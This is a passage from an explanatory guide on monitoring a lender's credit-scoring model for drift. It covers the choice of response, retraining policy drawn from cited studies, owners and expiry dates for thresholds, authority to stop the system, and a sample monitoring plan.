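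Then they **judge the harm**, and the size of a shift is a poor guide to it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of inputs might have little effect, while a short delay in updating another input could do serious damage. The lender's staff compare stated incomes with payslips for 200 applicants in the band from the six brokers and 200 from other brokers. They find overstated incomes in 60 of the first set and 10 of the second. With the correct incomes, most of the 60 would score above the limit. If the lender makes 500 such loans a month and 14% default, instead of the 8% the model predicts, each month of delay adds 30 defaults.

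Finally, the lender **chooses what to do**:

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The change is real but harmless so far | Watching never ends |
| Restrict | Staff can identify the cases at risk | Decisions become slower, or the problem moves elsewhere |
| Roll back | A recent release caused the fault | The old version may not work with current data |
| Retrain | Outcomes now depend on the inputs differently, and the records are sound | The new model learns from faulty or incomplete data |
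| Retire | The objective is wrong, or nobody can fix the fault | The replacement may be worse |

Here the lender restricts the system by requiring payslips from the six brokers' applicants before approving a loan. Rolling back would not help, because the model has not changed. Retraining could do harm, because the new model would learn that people with these stated incomes default more often than they used to, and would give higher risk scores to honest applicants from other brokers.

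A quicker option is an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output, which the Federal Reserve guidance lists as a possible response to a deteriorating model. The lender could add three points to the score of every applicant from the six brokers, but this would penalise the honest ones as well.

Sometimes it is better to act before finding the cause. If recorded incomes fall by a factor of 12 overnight, the lender should immediately stop rejecting applications automatically and send those cases to staff. It can resume automatic rejections the next day if the alarm turns out to be false.

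Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring after a response whether the original problem went away, how long recovery took, whether the problem came back, and whether the fix caused trouble elsewhere. The lender would want to know, for example, whether the brokers had begun to understate applicants' debts instead.

### Deciding when to retrain

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) bases the decision to retrain on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well each model is likely to perform. Suppose it costs the lender £60,000 to retrain and check a model, and each default costs it £2,000. Retraining early is worth the money only if it prevents more than 30 defaults before the next scheduled retraining. If that is six months away, the new model would have to prevent more than five defaults a month. If the lender also counted the harm to borrowers, preventing fewer defaults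 would be enough to justify retraining.

Retraining on a simple schedule may work better than retraining when an alarm goes off, which is what many teams do. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies in almost 4,000 runs on artificial data, network traffic and loans from the US lender LendingClub. The first policy retrained on a schedule, the second when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the third when a drift detector called ADWIN found a change in the error rate. Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready.

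For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, the schedule worked best after both sudden and gradual changes. On the artificial data, models retrained on the schedule were about 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than those retrained under the other policies. The error threshold used up most of its retrainings on noise before the real change came, and ADWIN missed gradual drift. These two triggers did better than the schedule only when conditions kept switching back and forth. If the model also updated itself after every outcome, the choice of policy made almost no difference.

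Slow retraining can also disrupt a schedule. With 20 retrainings planned over 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If a new model takes 520 cases to prepare and release, each retraining is still under way when the next is due, so only about half of them happen.

These results support scheduled retraining as the default, but they do not settle the question for a lender. Dasari used a simple linear model, added artificial changes to the real loan data, and assumed that each outcome was known immediately. If outcomes took a year to arrive, a trigger based on errors would react much later, and scheduled retraining would have to rely on older data.

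### When automatic retraining makes matters worse

Retraining without a human check can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. Suppose a data supplier puts monthly incomes in the annual income field for three weeks, and an alarm triggers retraining on that data. The new model learns that people recorded as earning £2,500 a year often repay their loans. After the supplier corrects the field, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to people who actually earn that little.

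Training on incomplete outcomes is just as dangerous. Most loans that default in their first year do so after the sixth month, so a program that labels every loan without a default as repaid will teach the model that recent borrowers are unusually safe. Waiting a full year for outcomes avoids this error, but the newest loans in the training data will then be a year old and may predate the change that raised the alarm.

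Retraining can also amplify a feedback loop when earlier decisions have influenced the outcomes, and it cannot repair a bad proxy.

Drift alone is a poor trigger, because it may be harmless. Dasari also examined card transactions in which 190 of 428 inputs had shifted, and found no consistent fall in performance. Fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated sharply, and ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

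The lender can automate the computing, but a person should decide whether to release the new model. That person would confirm that the inputs are sound and the outcomes complete, then check that the new model beats the old one on recent cases that neither was trained on. Naveed and colleagues suggest introducing automated responses in stages. The software first recommends an action, later carries it out with human approval, and acts alone only after it has proved reliable.

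### Owners, expiry dates and authority to stop

In workshops that Rao and colleagues held for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one participant said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor found an anomaly. Unclear responsibility is a common complaint. Thirty sources in Naveed and colleagues' review reported organisational or skill gaps, and only ten offered any help with them.

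Every monitor needs a named owner who investigates its alarms and a second person who approves any change to its threshold. The lender should write down the threshold, the reason for it and the intended response before seeing any results. It can still change a threshold in light of new evidence, but a loosened threshold should expire after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent because everyone forgot it.

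The same logic applies to the whole system. If approval to use the model expires after 12 months, somebody has to show that it still works, rather than doubters having to prove that it has failed. Barkett and colleagues recommend this approach for releasing AI systems in stages, where each new stage requires positive evidence of safety. They base their argument on past accidents and offer no trial showing that such rules prevent failures.

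An expiry date is hard to enforce if the lender cannot operate without the model. The lender needs a fallback, such as manual assessment or a simpler scorecard, and should test it on a small share of applications each year. Renewal can also become a formality. To help prevent this, the lender could give the people who approve renewals a comparison with the original reference period and a list of every threshold changed since launch.

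Somebody must also be able to stop the system. Barkett and colleagues argue that managers under pressure to launch should neither hold this authority nor be able to override it. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. At the lender, the head of risk could report directly to the board and be able to suspend automated approvals. A duty manager could pause them for 48 hours without asking anyone. Applications would then go to manual review, so a false alarm would delay applicants' decisions without causing them to lose the loan.

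### The lender's monitoring plan

The plan below brings these rules together with the lender's earlier tests. A different lender would need different thresholds.

| Measure | Failure it catches | Frequency | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and missing values of each input | Broken data | Daily | Average moves by 20%, or missing values rise by one point | Data engineer | Send affected cases to staff and repair the data |
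| Income estimates for stored statements | Supplier changes its software | Weekly | Any estimate moves by more than 10% | Data engineer | Check incomes by hand and retest the credit model |
| 200 random income checks | Income estimates get worse | Weekly | Lower bound on the error rate exceeds 10.8% | Operations manager | Check all incomes near the approval limit |
| Share of applicants in each score band | Slow drift | Monthly | Two points from the original period | Credit model manager | Locate the change within a week |
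| Actual and predicted default, by age of loan | Concept drift | Monthly | Gap clearly exceeds one point at 12 months, or a quarter of that at six | Head of risk | Tighten approvals, then decide whether to retrain |
| Default in the group kept at the ordinary interest rate | Higher interest causes defaults | Yearly | Default clearly higher among those charged more | Head of risk | Stop charging the higher rate |
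| Share of applicants with variable incomes | Decisions discourage applicants | Quarterly | Five points below the original period | Head of lending | Repeat the experiment with brokers |
| Survey of 400 borrowers | Default stops reflecting affordability | Quarterly | Difficulty four points above the first survey | Head of customer care | Suspend the latest collection change and read individual files |
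| Statements of the 50 highest-scoring applicants | Misread or inflated incomes | Monthly | More than eight errors | Fraud manager | Verify incomes from the same source |
| Decisions that staff override | Workarounds that hide a fault | Monthly | More than 5% | Operations manager | Interview staff and fix the cause |
| Looser thresholds and unexplained closures of alarms | Acceptance of failure | Quarterly | Any without a recorded reason | Internal auditor | Restore the threshold or reopen the alarm |
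| Approval of the whole system | Faults nobody chose to measure | Yearly | 12 months since the last approval | Board risk committee | Renew, restrict or retire |

Under this plan, the credit model manager would learn of the growing score band in month two or three instead of never. The income checks are probably the most expensive regular item. If each takes ten minutes, 200 a week take about 33 hours, or nearly one full-time job.

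### How well tested is this kind of practice?

Direct evidence is thin, since only nine sources in Naveed and colleagues' review tested a monitor in live use. Of the 45 that presented an approach or tool without formally evaluating it, 42 were non-academic, mainly the websites of monitoring tools. Some companies cite customer numbers instead. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but this does not show that its alarms are accurate.

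Existing evaluations mostly measure how well and how fast a tool detects problems, and rarely whether staff then fixed anything or customers were better off. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites.

The NIST paper by Rao and colleagues helps explain why practice lags behind. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they had no agreed baselines and no thresholds for deciding when a deviation needs action. They also said that reliable data on outcomes was scarce and monitoring was expensive. One said companies had no incentive to build monitoring unless customers would pay for the extra feature. Another complained that approval for a field study could take months, even if the study was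 exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. The paper records what practitioners said, so it cannot show how common each problem is.

The lender can at least test its own response. Once a quarter, it could plant a fault, as the auditor did, and time how long staff take to notice it, find the cause and decide what to do. Naveed and colleagues recommend planting faults to evaluate monitoring tools, but this drill would also test the staff.

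### Lighter monitoring for low-stakes systems

Few organisations could maintain a 12-part plan for every model. More monitoring is not always safer, because the same people have to divide their attention among more alarms. Naveed and colleagues warn that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more manual work without improving the response.

The Federal Reserve guidance allows lighter treatment for models that a bank judges immaterial, given their purpose and how much the business depends on them. It may be enough to keep a list of these models and monitor their performance and the conditions under which they could become material.

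Suppose the lender uses a model to choose what time of day to send payment reminders. A poor choice does little harm, and the lender can correct it the next day. A named owner, a log, a yearly comparison with the original period and an expiry date would probably be enough.

But the stakes can rise without any change to the model. If the lender later uses the same scores to decide who gets a reminder at all, some borrowers may miss payments because nobody reminded them. Several minor models can also fail together if they rely on the same data, and small harms to each person add up when a system deals with millions. The category should depend on the worst plausible decision, how many people it affects, how easily the organisation can reverse it, and how soon anyone would notice it without a monitor. The owner should have to reclassify the model before anyone uses it for a new purpose.
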